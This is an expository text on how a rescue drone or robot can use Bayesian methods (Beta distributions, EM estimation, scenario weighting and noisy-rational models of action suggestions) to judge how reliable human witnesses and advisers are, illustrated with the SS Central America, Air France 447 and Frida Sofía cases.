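The drone has so far used a false-report rate of 0.2 for the walker without any evidence about her. Her own record would give a better estimate, if the drone can check what she says. It can rarely check a sighting of the hiker, but people on a search also report smaller things, such as a blue tent by the stream or a tree across the trail, and the drone can fly past and look.

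### Counting right and wrong reports

One correct report from a stranger proves little, so the drone should store a spread of possible reliabilities for her instead of a single number. Designers usually use a *Beta distribution*, which gives a probability density to every reliability x between 0 and 1:

density of x ∝ x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

The numbers α and β work like counts of right and wrong reports, and the mean is α ÷ (α + β). If the walker's reliability is x, she reports correctly with probability x and wrongly with probability 1 − x. Bayes' rule therefore adds 1 to α for each correct report and 1 to β for each wrong one.

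Suppose the walker starts at Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80. The drone checks five of her reports and finds two correct and three wrong. She is now at Beta(10, 5), with a mean of 0.67. The same five reports would have a different effect on someone with a shorter or longer record:

| Starting distribution | Starting mean | After two correct and three wrong | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | Beta(2.8, 3.2) | 0.47 |
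| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | Beta(10, 5) | 0.67 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | Beta(82, 23) | 0.78 |

The walker's false-report rate is now 0.33. If she then says the hiker is in D, the robot gives her report less weight than before and raises the probability of D from 0.10 to 0.38, instead of to 0.47.

If she reports the blue tent, the drone should add to β only if she saw something else, because the four-sector table already accounts for her naming the wrong sector.

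The drone also checks a biased sample of reports. It flies to places that already look promising, so it tests the reports that agree with its belief and leaves the surprising ones untested. Checking a few reports at random would correct this but use some extra battery power.

### People who tire or improve

A single score is too crude for a volunteer who watches video, because misses and false alarms have different consequences. The drone can model her reliability with two Beta distributions, one for how often she reports a person when someone is there and one for how often she does so when no one is. Suppose they start at Beta(8, 2) and Beta(1, 19), with means of 0.80 and 0.05. The team then mixes in 50 test pictures, ten of which contain a person. She finds the person in six of those ten and marks none of the other 40.

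Her distributions become Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1, 59), with means of 0.70 and 0.017. If she is watching sector B, where the prior is 0.30, a sighting now raises the probability to 0.95 instead of 0.87, but her silence lowers it to 0.12 instead of 0.08. A single accuracy score would be 92 per cent, since she was right on 46 of the 50 pictures, but it would not show that she missed four people. Someone who never marked anything would have scored 80 per cent.

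Simple counting also assumes that a person's reliability stays the same. A volunteer at Beta(80, 20) might drop to a reliability of 0.5 after a long shift. If the drone then checks another 50 of her reports and half are right, her score is still 0.70. The usual remedy is to multiply both counts by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.9, before adding each new result. Old reports then count for less, and after the same 50 checks her score is about 0.51.

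With this kind of forgetting, the order of the results matters. The walker who started at Beta(8, 2) would end at 0.61 if her three wrong reports came last and at 0.66 if they came first. Forgetting also makes the score noisier, because the drone is relying on so few recent reports. Even if someone's reliability stayed at 0.8, her score would typically be off by about 0.09. A designer could also make old counts fade with time on watch and restore them after a break, since breaks reduce the decline in attention.

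### When the robot can't be sure who was right

A robot can often check people's answers only against its own belief. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, studied an office robot that loses track of where it is and asks the occupant of the nearest office. They wanted the robot to learn each person's availability and accuracy, the two quantities HARPS uses, while it worked. Earlier methods needed an oracle who was always available.

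Because the robot is unsure of its location, it is also unsure whom it has just asked. It therefore divides the credit or blame in proportion to its belief about where it is. If it is 70 per cent sure it is outside Room 2 and 30 per cent sure it is outside Room 3, and nobody answers, it adds 0.7 of an unanswered question to the record of the person in Room 2 and 0.3 to that of the person in Room 3. It treats answers in a similar way when it estimates accuracy.

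In a small simulation with two people who always answered correctly, the robot estimated their availability at 67 and 41 per cent; the true values were 70 and 40. But Rosenthal and colleagues warn that the estimates may never reach the true values. For example, if one person always answers and her neighbour never does, the robot will still attribute some of his silences to her.

Learning also took 1,000 to 2,000 runs of the task and made the robot try actions it had no other reason to take. It earned an average of 3.0 points, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true values from the start. A robot that always followed its current best plan earned 4.7, although it did very badly when it began with the wrong route. A thousand practice runs would be feasible for an office-cleaning robot but not for a rescue drone.

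The office robot recalculates its plan only when someone's record differs from its assumption by more than chance would easily explain. If it assumes a person will answer 70 per cent of questions, it keeps its plan when she answers 10 out of 20 but recalculates when she answers 9. A search drone could use the same test to decide when to tell the coordinator that a volunteer may need a rest.

Seo and Kia (2023), in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization*, apply Beta distributions to drawings. Operators watch drone video and circle the area where they see a moving target. The software updates its map of the target's position first, and then uses the new map to judge each operator. It adds to α the probability that the target is inside her circle. It adds to β the number of map points in the circle, minus that probability. (In the tests, it multiplied both additions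 by a small weight.)

In a simulated test with three drones and two operators, about ten drawings reduced the typical error in the target's position. They helped most when the drones lost sight of the target for 2 to 4 seconds at a time:

| Condition | Error with drones only | Error with drones and drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone detects the target 80% of the time | 0.39 m | 0.38 m |
| Three losses of sight | 0.52 m | 0.44 m |
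| Seven losses of sight | 0.65 m | 0.48 m |

The reliability scores are less convincing. If an operator always circled 20 map points and was always right, her score would still fall towards 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. One of the two operators did lose reliability for drawing large circles that were correct, though she may only have been honest about how precisely she could see.

Taken literally, the printed formula also multiplies the odds that the target is at a point inside the circle by a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the operator's reliability. When a is below 0.5, circling an area therefore lowers the odds that the target is there. The drawings still improved the results, so it is unclear how the software handled this. A designer could avoid the problem by using the circle's size to set the shape of the likelihood, and reliability only to represent how likely the circle is to contain the target.

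Seo and Kia intend their method to follow changes in an operator's reliability. But the counts only grow, and Seo and Kia prove that each score settles at a fixed value. If an operator tires late in a long shift, her score will hardly move. Forgetting older evidence would help here too.

### Estimating the facts and the people together

When several people answer the same questions, the robot can compare their answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out how to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, for doctors who had assessed the same patients when nobody knew the correct assessments. The expectation-maximisation (EM) method starts with estimates of the correct answers, uses them to estimate each person's error rates, uses those rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

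Suppose three volunteers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each check the same 50 pictures for people. All three agree on 30. On each of the remaining 20, one volunteer disagrees with the other two: Carla on 13, Ben on 4 and Ana on 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half the pictures contain a person and that each volunteer is equally accurate on both kinds of picture.

The drone begins by assuming that the majority is always right. Ana was then right on 47 pictures out of 50, Ben on 46 and Carla on 37, which gives them accuracies of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.74. Next it looks again at the three pictures on which Ana disagreed with the others. The odds that Ben and Carla are right about one of them are:

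(0.92 ÷ 0.08) × (0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.94 ÷ 0.06) = 2.1 to 1

That is a probability of 0.68, so the drone counts Ana as 0.32 right on each of these pictures instead of simply wrong. It treats the other pictures in the same way, recalculates all three accuracies and repeats the process.

| Volunteer | Accuracy after majority vote | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Ben | 0.92 | 0.90 |
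| Carla | 0.74 | 0.70 |

By the end, the probability that Ben and Carla are right when Ana disagrees with them has fallen to 0.525, so the drone should have someone look at those three pictures again.

Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a table of error rates for each person and how common each answer is. *Maximum Likelihood Analysis of Conflicting Observations in Social Sensing* (Wang, Kaplan and Abdelzaher, 2014) adapts the approach to networks of people who report events. According to Wakayama and Ahmed, work by Wang's group estimates yes-or-no facts together with each person's false-alarm and miss rates, but doesn't consider which of several targets a report describes.

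Two explanations fit the agreement between volunteers equally well. Ana, Ben and Carla could be right 95, 90 and 70 per cent of the time, or they could be *wrong* that often, with the true answers all reversed. Starting from the majority vote assumes the first explanation. That is sensible if people are usually right about what they see, but the pictures can't prove that they are.

The method fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Carla sit together and always give the same answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time, while Ana works alone and is right 95 per cent of the time. Ana will agree with them on about 34 pictures out of 50 and disagree on 16. The majority vote gives Ben and Carla an estimated accuracy of 1.00 and Ana 0.68. Repeating the steps never changes these estimates, because Ben and Carla always agree with each other. Ana is right on about 14 of the 16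 disputed pictures, but the drone accepts Ben and Carla's answer every time.

This can happen even if Ben and Carla don't sit together. The same camouflage, glare or misplaced mark on a display could lead several people to the same wrong answer, and the method would then rate anyone who answered correctly as less reliable. It works best with many small questions answered by people who have seen things from different viewpoints, and a search rarely provides those conditions.

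### A captain whom nobody could test

Some witnesses make only one important statement. In September 1857, the steamship *SS Central America* sank in a hurricane while carrying gold to New York. About 425 people died, including the captain, William Herndon. In 1985, a private company hired the mathematician Lawrence Stone to map the probable position of the wreck, which lay almost 8,000 feet down. He had to rely on reports made more than a century earlier.

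Stone told The Naked Scientists in *How to Find a Sunken Ship of Gold* (2017) that Herndon had shouted his position to a passing ship at about six in the evening, two hours before his own ship sank. The team also knew the position of a ship that picked up survivors at about eight the next morning. Nobody could count Herndon's correct and incorrect reports, but the team could estimate the error of the instruments used to make them. Kinder writes in *Ship of Gold in the Deep Blue Sea* that a former Coast Guard officer told the team that sextant and chronometer readings of the time would be off by no more than four nautical miles.

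The age of the information mattered more. *Searching for the SS Central America* (2014), a simplified reconstruction of Stone's calculation, states that Herndon had taken his reading at seven that morning. The ship then drifted without engine or sails for 13 hours before she sank. The reconstruction assumes an ocean current of 1 to 1.5 knots, which would have carried her 13 to 20 nautical miles, so even an honest captain with an accurate reading could have sent the searchers to the wrong place.

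In the slides for a lecture, Stone (2017), in *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft*, sets out how he handles such evidence. He sorts the information into *scenarios*, each a consistent story of what happened, and simulates a probability map for each one. He then combines the maps, weighting each by the probability that its scenario is correct:

P(wreck in cell) = the sum of P(scenario) × P(wreck in cell | scenario) over all scenarios

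Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario based on the captain's position has a weight of 0.6 and one based on the survivors' rescue has 0.4. A cell with a probability of 0.10 in the captain's scenario and 0.02 in the rescue scenario has a probability of 0.068 on the combined map.

A failed search changes the weights as well as the map. Suppose the searched area holds 70 per cent of the probability on the captain's map and 20 per cent on the rescue ship's map, and the sonar detects a wreck there 90 per cent of the time. The chance of finding nothing is 0.37 if the captain's scenario is right and 0.82 if the rescue ship's is. The weights become 0.40 for the captain and 0.60 for the rescue ship, so the searchers now rely more on the rescue ship, although nobody has tested either witness directly.

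The starting weights are a matter of judgement. Samuelson reports in *Search research* that Bernard Koopman, the founder of search theory, objected to such subjective probabilities, and that Stone replied that the theory is hard to apply without them. Stone is surely right about single events, since the sinking can't be repeated to measure how often the ship lands in each place. But the numbers then deserve scrutiny. Kinder describes how the expedition's leader, Tommy Thompson, kept telephoning Stone to ask how critical each assumption was and what would change if the hurricane had been stronger.

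On the finished map, each cell covered a two-mile square, and the most likely cell had only a 7.3 per cent chance of containing the wreck. The searchers found a promising target among the most likely cells, but Thompson still sent the ship on to cells with probabilities of only a few in a thousand. Stone's 1992 paper, *Search for the SS Central America*, states that the plan based on the map led to the wreck. One success can't show that the weights were accurate, because many different weights could have led to the same place.

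### Ten witnesses who count as two

Herndon's position and the rescue ship's presumably came from different navigators, so a mistake by one wouldn't have misled the other. But the searchers needed the same kind of estimates of wind and current to turn either position into a map, so an error there could have shifted both maps.

In the search for the hiker, a second independent report of D raised its probability from 0.47 to 0.88. If the second walker only repeats what the first one told her, the probability should stay at 0.47. The same applies if the drone asks the first walker again. Rosenthal and colleagues write that their office robot doesn't get a new observation by asking the same person again, as it would by rereading a noisy sensor.

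Often the drone won't know whether the second walker is repeating a rumour. If it thinks there is an even chance, the probability of D should rise to 0.59, which is closer to 0.47 than to 0.88. A repeated report always matches the first, while an independent one often wouldn't, so the agreement itself raises the chance of a rumour from 0.50 to 0.72.

People's errors can also be partly related without anyone repeating anyone else. If n people make estimates whose errors all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

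effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Witnesses | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If witnesses' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten witnesses count as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of witnesses can count as more than two. With the same correlation, the average of the 25 estimates of the hiker's distance would be off by about 36 metres instead of 10.

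The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a rough guide for reports such as "D". By this rough estimate, ten reports of D with a correlation of 0.5 raise the probability of D to about 0.83. A drone that treated the reports as independent would put the chance of a mistake below one in a hundred million.

Stone faced this problem with instruments in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The aircraft carried two underwater beacons, and ships listening for them heard neither. He put the chance of hearing at least one beacon within range at 0.92 if the beacons failed independently, but only 0.72 if both survived or failed together. Stone's group used 0.77, a compromise that gave most of the weight to the second case.

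If beacon failures were independent, hearing nothing would have cut the odds that the wreck was in the searched area by a factor of about twelve, but by a factor of less than four if a common cause could disable both beacons. Stone concludes that the crash probably did disable both. The 2011 search began where the wreck was likely to be if both beacons had failed, and it found the wreck within a week.

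### The girl who was not there

On 19 September 2017, an earthquake brought down part of the Enrique Rébsamen school in Mexico City, killing 19 children and seven adults. Rescuers soon believed they had made contact with a girl under the rubble. According to early news reports, she moved her hand when they shouted to her, and a search dog confirmed that someone was alive. She was said to be a 12-year-old named Frida Sofía, and Mexican television followed the rescue live, but she did not exist. Two days after the earthquake, the navy announced that all the school's children were dead, in hospital or safe at home.

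A robot that counted the statements from rescuers, officers and reporters would have been almost certain the girl was there, because the three groups seemed to confirm one another. But the officers were repeating what the rescuers told them, and the reporters were repeating both. The rescuers were straining to interpret faint signs from the same heap of rubble, and after the first report they all expected to find a girl. Her name and age added detail to the story, but no one who had seen her clearly had come forward.

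The best evidence against the story was that no parents were looking for a daughter called Frida Sofía. Suppose the statements had raised the probability of a trapped pupil to 0.90, and that a real pupil's family would have stayed silent only 5 per cent of the time. Hearing from no family should then have lowered the probability to 0.31.

A probability of 0.31 would still have justified digging, and the navy said an adult might be alive in the ruins. But a lower estimate matters when rescuers have to divide their people among several collapsed buildings. A robot can guard against this kind of error by storing where each report came from. Before it updates its belief, it should ask whether the speaker saw the event herself or heard about it from someone else. It can then group reports with a common origin and count each group roughly once.

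### Crowds and liars

In some experiments, a crowd steers a robot over the internet. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki and colleagues, 2011) introduced Legion, a system that combined the key presses of several online workers into one stream of commands. It could give more influence to workers who had recently agreed with the rest, or put the worker with the most influence in charge for a while. This filters out people who have wandered off or are pressing keys for fun. It also filters out the one worker who has noticed a staircase ahead and is trying to turn. (A person who is good at spotting things may be bad at choosing routes, so the robot needs a separate model for the quality of recommended actions.)

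A liar can also defeat these methods deliberately. Someone could send the drone 50 true reports about tents and fallen trees, which would move its estimate of their reliability from Beta(8, 2) to Beta(58, 2), and then falsely report that the hiker is in D. The drone would raise the probability of D to 0.62. The 50 true reports are weak evidence that the last one is true, because the liar chose which report to falsify. One person could also use ten accounts to pose as ten witnesses, and EM would rate the accounts as more reliable because they agree.

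Designers can limit the damage by setting a minimum false-report rate. If the drone never assumes a rate below 0.2, the remark about the lake can't shift the odds by more than 43 to 1, even if the speaker has a perfect record. The drone can also ask someone with no connection to the speaker to confirm any report that would divert the whole search.

The drone should also be cautious about reversing reports from people who are usually wrong. Reversing works for someone who reliably confuses left and right, but a liar who discovered the rule could tell the truth and have the drone believe the opposite. It is safer to treat reports from very unreliable people as uninformative.

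### Witnesses whom the robot never checks

Most witnesses are strangers, so the drone has to start by assuming they are of average reliability. A designer might use separate averages for groups such as tourists, teenagers or people who speak the local language poorly. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. A robot that uses group averages can do the same harm without anyone intending it, and the missing person may also suffer as a result.

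Suppose the drone assumes a false-report rate of 0.6 for tourists. When a tourist correctly reports D, the probability of D rises only to 0.24, while that of A is 0.34, so the drone searches A first. If a ground team then finds the hiker and nobody checks the tourist's report against the result, neither her record nor that of tourists as a group improves. With a rate of 0.2, the drone would have searched D first and found that she was right.

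A strong starting assumption also takes many reports to overcome. If the estimate of a tourist's reliability starts at Beta(10, 10), five correct reports raise its mean from 0.50 to only 0.60. The same reports raise it to 0.86 if the estimate starts at Beta(1, 1), which has the same mean but much less certainty.

A person may seem less reliable than they are because the robot's speech recogniser has mistranscribed their foreign-accented speech. Rescue services should therefore keep the original recordings and compare how often the drone discounted reports from each group that later proved true. Distance, light, viewing angle and the time since the sighting are fairer grounds for discounting a report than group membership, and they bear more directly on whether the tourist could have seen the hiker.

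## Treating a suggested action as evidence

Some advisers recommend an action without saying where they think the hiker is. Suppose the drone hovers where the four sectors meet, with C and D to its left and A and B to its right. It hasn't searched anywhere yet, so it gives the left a probability of only 0.30. A ranger who knows the valley then radios "go left". She may have found a footprint, or remembered a path that lost walkers tend to take. Whatever her reason, she was more likely to say "left" if he is on the left, so her suggestion is evidence about where he is. (If she had the authority to order the turn and did so, the drone would have to make it whatever it concluded about the hiker.)

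Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, explain the idea with an example from aviation. A pilot flying low knows that another aircraft is to the left, and an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. Turning towards traffic makes sense only if there is a worse hazard elsewhere, such as high ground ahead, so the pilot should now consider such a hazard more likely. Their robot makes the same inference using Bayes' rule. For each possible state of the world, it uses its own policy to work out how likely someone who knew that state would be to recommend the action. It then updates its beliefs as it would after any other observation.

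### The noisy-rational model

The main version of the method uses the *noisy-rational model*, which assumes that people recommend better actions more often:

P(suggestion a | state s) = e^(λ × Q(s, a)) ÷ the sum of e^(λ × Q(s, k)) over all actions k

The action's value, Q(s, a), is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. λ (lambda) is the *rationality coefficient*. When λ is 0, the adviser chooses at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the same model under the name Boltzmann rationality.

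*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) illustrates the formula with three actions worth 5, 4 and 3. If the hiker is on the left, these could be the values of the drone going left, hovering and going right. If he is on the right, the values of going left and going right are swapped.

| λ | Chance of recommending the best, middle and worst action | Belief that he is on the left after "go left" |
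|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.9999 |

With λ = 1, the probabilities of sectors A to D change from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.14, 0.10, 0.51 and 0.25. C remains twice as likely as D, because "go left" is equally good advice for both.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, λ = 1 would have the effect that λ = 10 had before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can estimate λ from people's choices without a known reward function. In Ray and colleagues' search system, finding the man was worth 1,000 points. With λ = 1, an adviser would have less than one chance in 22,000 of recommending an action 10 points worse than the best. A designer can't copy λ from one task to another,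 because it could imply an adviser more careful than any volunteer, as it would here.

In the last row of the table, one remark makes the drone almost certain, which is the same fault the lake formula has without its constant term. In a variant described in the survey, the person follows the noisy-rational model 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses completely at random. With λ = 5, this would limit the drone's probability for the left to 0.92.

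The noisy-rational model also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This assumption suits an adviser choosing between two similar routes, but a ranger who mixes up left and right will do so even when the mistake is serious. Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2022 paper offers a simpler model for such cases. The adviser names the best action with a fixed probability τ and otherwise names one of the other actions, each with equal probability.

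### Updating compared with obeying

A drone that only obeys the ranger turns left and searches C. If it finds nothing, it still believes A is most likely, at 0.48, so it turns round and flies to A unless she speaks again. If a drone that updated its belief with λ = 1 finds nothing in C, it believes D is most likely, at 0.43, and stays on the left, so her one suggestion affects both decisions.

The drone can also learn from a suggestion it doesn't follow. If earlier searches had reduced the probability that the target was on the left to 0.05, the suggestion "go left" would raise it to 0.28. The drone would still go right, but it would need less further evidence to switch to the left.

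Asmar and Kochenderfer compared the two approaches in 2022 in two standard simulated games. In Tag, a robot chases an opponent that it can see only when both are in the same square. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a correct tag and loses 10 for a mistaken one. In RockSample, a rover starts with the locations of some rocks but no information about which are worth sampling. It can check a rock from a distance with an imperfect sensor. The rover gains 10 points for a good sample, loses 10 for a bad one and gains 10 for leaving the area.

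With an adviser that knew everything, the robot in Tag scored −1.6 when it obeyed suggestions, −1.8 when it used them to update its beliefs, and −10.7 when it acted alone. Updating can hardly do better than obeying when the adviser is always right. But in a RockSample game with four rocks, the obedient rover received 8.4 suggestions per run that differed from its own plan, while the rover that updated its beliefs using the simpler model received 2.8. Their scores were similar, at 16.9 and 16.4. A human adviser would therefore have had to correct the updating rover about a third as often.

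The advantage of treating suggestions as evidence grew when the advice became unreliable. Robots that did this still performed better than an unaided robot when more than half of the suggestions were random.

### Learning how good the adviser is

In the 2022 method, the designer has to choose λ in advance. *Learning to Trust* treats λ as unknown to the robot. The adviser has a hidden *type*, which is a λ of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, and the robot holds a joint belief about the type and the state of the world, which it updates after each suggestion.

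Suppose the drone starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the five types, giving an average type of 3.0. The ranger says "go left". The drone learns little about her from this alone, because it doesn't know whether she is right. If a ground team then finds the hiker on the left, the average rises to 3.5. If they find him on the right, it falls to 0.5, and the probability that she was choosing at random rises from 0.10 to 0.58. One bad mistake changes the drone's estimate much more than one success, because the better types almost never recommend the worst action.

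Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method with simulated advisers that sent a free suggestion at every step. The table shows the average score per trial in Tag and in a RockSample game with eight rocks.

| Robot | Tag, poor advice (λ = 1) | Tag, good advice (λ = 5) | Rocks, poor advice | Rocks, good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Always follows | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
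| Assumes λ = 1 | −8.0 | −3.9 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns λ | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

An obedient robot did worse with poor advice than with no advice, but the same advice helped a robot that used it to update its beliefs. An adviser with a λ of 1 is often wrong but is right more often than chance, so the updating robot could combine many weak hints.

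The robot that learned λ did about as well as one given the correct value. In the rock game, overtrust was the more harmful mistake. Assuming λ was 5 when it was really 1 lost 8.6 points compared with using the correct value, and the rover did worse than it did on its own. Assuming 1 when the truth was 5 lost only 1.0. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains this mathematically. If a person's choice is worse than the best one, its probability under the model shrinks exponentially as the assumed coefficient grows. A robot with too high a coefficient will therefore favor almost any other explanation over the possibility that the person made a mistake.

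### When the adviser gets worse

An adviser's reliability can change during a mission. *Learning to Trust* compares a static model, in which the adviser's type never changes, with a dynamic one, in which the type has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step. When it changes, each of the other four types is equally likely.

When the advice in Tag deteriorated, the dynamic robot soon recovered, but the static one went on trusting the adviser for much longer. To see why, suppose the ranger has recommended the best action 100 times in a row, and the drone can check this each time. Each success makes "λ = 5" about three times as likely relative to "random", so the odds against "random" reach about 10^47 to 1. If she then starts choosing at random, it takes about 28 suggestions to bring those odds back to even, although the types in between will become more probable sooner. In the dynamic model,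 the possibility of a change keeps the probability of "random" at 0.0125 or more before each new suggestion, so a few bad suggestions are enough for the drone to stop trusting her.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026), a method for estimating how reliable language models are as advisers, also makes smaller corrections as it becomes more certain. It corrects its estimate by a fraction v ÷ (1 + v) of each surprise, where v is its remaining uncertainty, so the correction is half the surprise when v is 1 but only an eleventh when v is 0.1. Its estimates fell when the advisers received more misleading information, but didn't match how often the advisers were right.

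A drawback of the dynamic model is that the drone loses what it has learned about good advisers as well as bad ones. If the drone is certain that the ranger's λ is 10 and then hears nothing for 32 steps, about the length of a trial in Tag, the probability it assigns to that value falls to 0.30. Asmar and Kochenderfer point out that real changes in reliability often follow identifiable events, such as a new operator taking over. A search drone could reset its estimate when the shift changes and keep it mostly unchanged otherwise.

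### Advice that costs a turn

The 2025 paper also lets the robot ask for a suggestion. To plan its questions, the robot first solves the task without asking, which gives it a value for every action. It then uses those values to predict how each type of adviser would answer. In Tag, asking uses up a turn while the opponent keeps moving. The scores below are again averages per trial, with the number of requests in brackets.

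| Adviser's λ | Robot alone | Assumes λ = 5 | Learns, static | Learns, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.77 | −15.01 (21.57) | −11.28 (0.33) | −12.64 (5.75) |
| 1 | −10.77 | −11.74 (9.17) | −11.01 (5.29) | −11.09 (6.37) |
| 2 | −10.77 | −9.41 (5.73) | −9.13 (4.53) | −9.15 (4.50) |
| 5 | −10.77 | −7.34 (3.53) | −7.36 (3.22) | −7.41 (3.04) |
| 10 | −10.77 | −7.05 (3.19) | −7.06 (3.01) | −7.17 (2.80) |

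With an adviser who chose at random, the static robot soon stopped asking and averaged 0.33 requests per trial. Its slowness to revise its view of the adviser helped here. The dynamic robot kept allowing for the possibility that the adviser had improved, so it asked again. Both still scored below the robot alone when λ was 0 or 1, because finding out that advice is poor also uses up turns.

Limiting the robot to one request per trial made learning harder. The researchers set the adviser's λ to 5, 3, 1, 0 and 10 in turn. When the advice became poor, both learning robots did better than one that always assumed λ = 5, but they scored lower than a robot working alone.

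The learning robots had a different problem in the four-rock game, where each request for advice deducted 1 point. Neither ever asked, even when the adviser's λ was 10. A robot that assumed λ = 5 asked that adviser about 2.7 times per trial and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 for a robot working alone. The paper treats the learning robots' decision not to ask as rational, given their initial beliefs. But a robot that never asks can't discover that its adviser is excellent. A search drone with no record of the ranger could likewise fly the whole mission without calling her, so it would help to have it ask her a few questions before take-off, when asking carries little penalty.

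### A rule-based adviser

In all these tests, the program generated the adviser's suggestions with the same noisy-rational formula that the robot used to interpret them. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore also tested Tag with an adviser that followed a simple rule. It suggested north, west or east when the opponent was within two squares of the wall on that side and the robot was not, and otherwise made no suggestion.

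With this adviser, the dynamic robot scored −7.35 and the static one −7.46, both far above the −10.77 of a robot alone, so the method can use advice from someone who doesn't follow the formula. But a robot that always assumed λ = 5 scored −7.53, so learning the adviser's type added little here. The rule-based adviser was also ignorant rather than mistaken, since it only pointed to walls that the opponent was near. No human gave advice in either paper, so neither experiment tested how the method handles human mistakes.

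### An adviser who is guessing

The formula calculates how likely a suggestion is in each state by assuming the adviser knows that state. Suppose the ranger's only information is the drone's own map. The map gives the right a probability of 0.70, so she says "go right". With λ = 1, the drone then raises that probability to 0.95. It has counted its own prior twice, because her suggestion was based only on that prior.

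The 2022 experiments included advisers with partial knowledge but couldn't reveal this error. If a suggestion matched the robot's planned action, the software skipped the update to save computing time. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that skipping these updates made a negligible difference in their games but warn that it could matter elsewhere.

The noisy-rational method worked less well when the adviser had only partial knowledge. In one test, the adviser initially believed that each good rock had a 75 per cent chance of being good and each bad rock a 25 per cent chance. The rover scored 13.7 by obeying and between 13.4 and 13.7 with the noisy-rational model, so updating with that model no longer helped. The simpler model, with its fixed chance of error, scored 14.4 to 14.6.

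A later method drops the assumption that the adviser knows the truth. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024), the robot lists the beliefs its adviser could hold, given everything she might have observed. It discards those under which she would have suggested a different action, then combines the rest with its own belief. Suppose the ranger would say "go right" based on the map alone. If she says "go right", the drone keeps the possibility that she knows nothing new. If she says "go left", she must have seen or heard something that outweighs the map.

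In a puzzle about which door hides a tiger, two agents that exchanged only suggestions scored 58.5, almost as much as the 59.5 they would have scored by sharing every observation. Decisions based on one agent's observations scored 34.3. In a harder game with two Mars rovers, the agents scored 19.8 with suggestions, 23.9 with every observation shared and 16.4 with one agent's observations, so suggestions delivered less than half of the possible gain. A suggestion can leave out useful information because many different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation.

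This method needs stronger assumptions in other ways. The robot must know how its adviser makes decisions, and the adviser must always recommend the best action given what she believes. If the ranger says "left" when she means "right", the drone will rule out the belief she actually holds and keep only ones she doesn't.

### An adviser with another aim

The model also depends on the adviser and the robot having the same goal. The ranger might say "go left" because a helicopter is approaching from the right, or because she is looking for the missing trail runner. The drone would still raise its probability that the hiker is on the left from 0.30 to 0.76, and would search C and D for a reason unrelated to him. Asking her why she recommends the turn would prevent this more reliably than adjusting λ.

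*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the goal as something to infer. Its data are 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who pushed a robot arm when they wanted it to move differently. Unlike the suggestions in Tag and RockSample, these came from real people. But a search drone may be unsure about both the ranger's aim and the hiker's position, and a single "go left" could reflect either one.

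### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Errors in the noisy-rational model are random, so each suggestion counts as an independent sample of the adviser's judgement. If the ranger says "go left" three times because the drone hasn't moved, the probability assigned to the left rises to 0.99 instead of staying at 0.76. As with repeated reports, the drone should count her opinion only once.

People can also err in consistent ways. A volunteer who thinks only about the next ten minutes may always recommend the nearest sector, leading the drone to conclude that the hiker is probably close by. *Human irrationality* (2021) studied robots that use the same formula to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, rather than a hiker's location from advice. Short-sightedness and other consistent errors did far more harm when the robot assumed noisy rationality than when it knew what kind of error people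 were making.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that in some settings the noisy-rational model predicts people no better than a random baseline. If the values of two routes are known and fixed, the model keeps predicting the better route however often someone takes the other. The paper instead uses a probability distribution over whole policies, so the robot can learn a person's habits. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes a smaller change and lets the model's rationality coefficient vary with the situation. This would let a robot trust suggestions more in some situations than in others, as contextual discounting does for reports.

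### Advice that is reliably bad

The lowest type in *Learning to Trust* is 0, an adviser who chooses at random. No type represents an adviser who is usually wrong, whether by mistake or because they want the search to fail. Asmar and Kochenderfer say the 2022 method is "not resilient to bad actors", because the robot's belief would shift towards whatever would explain the bad suggestions.

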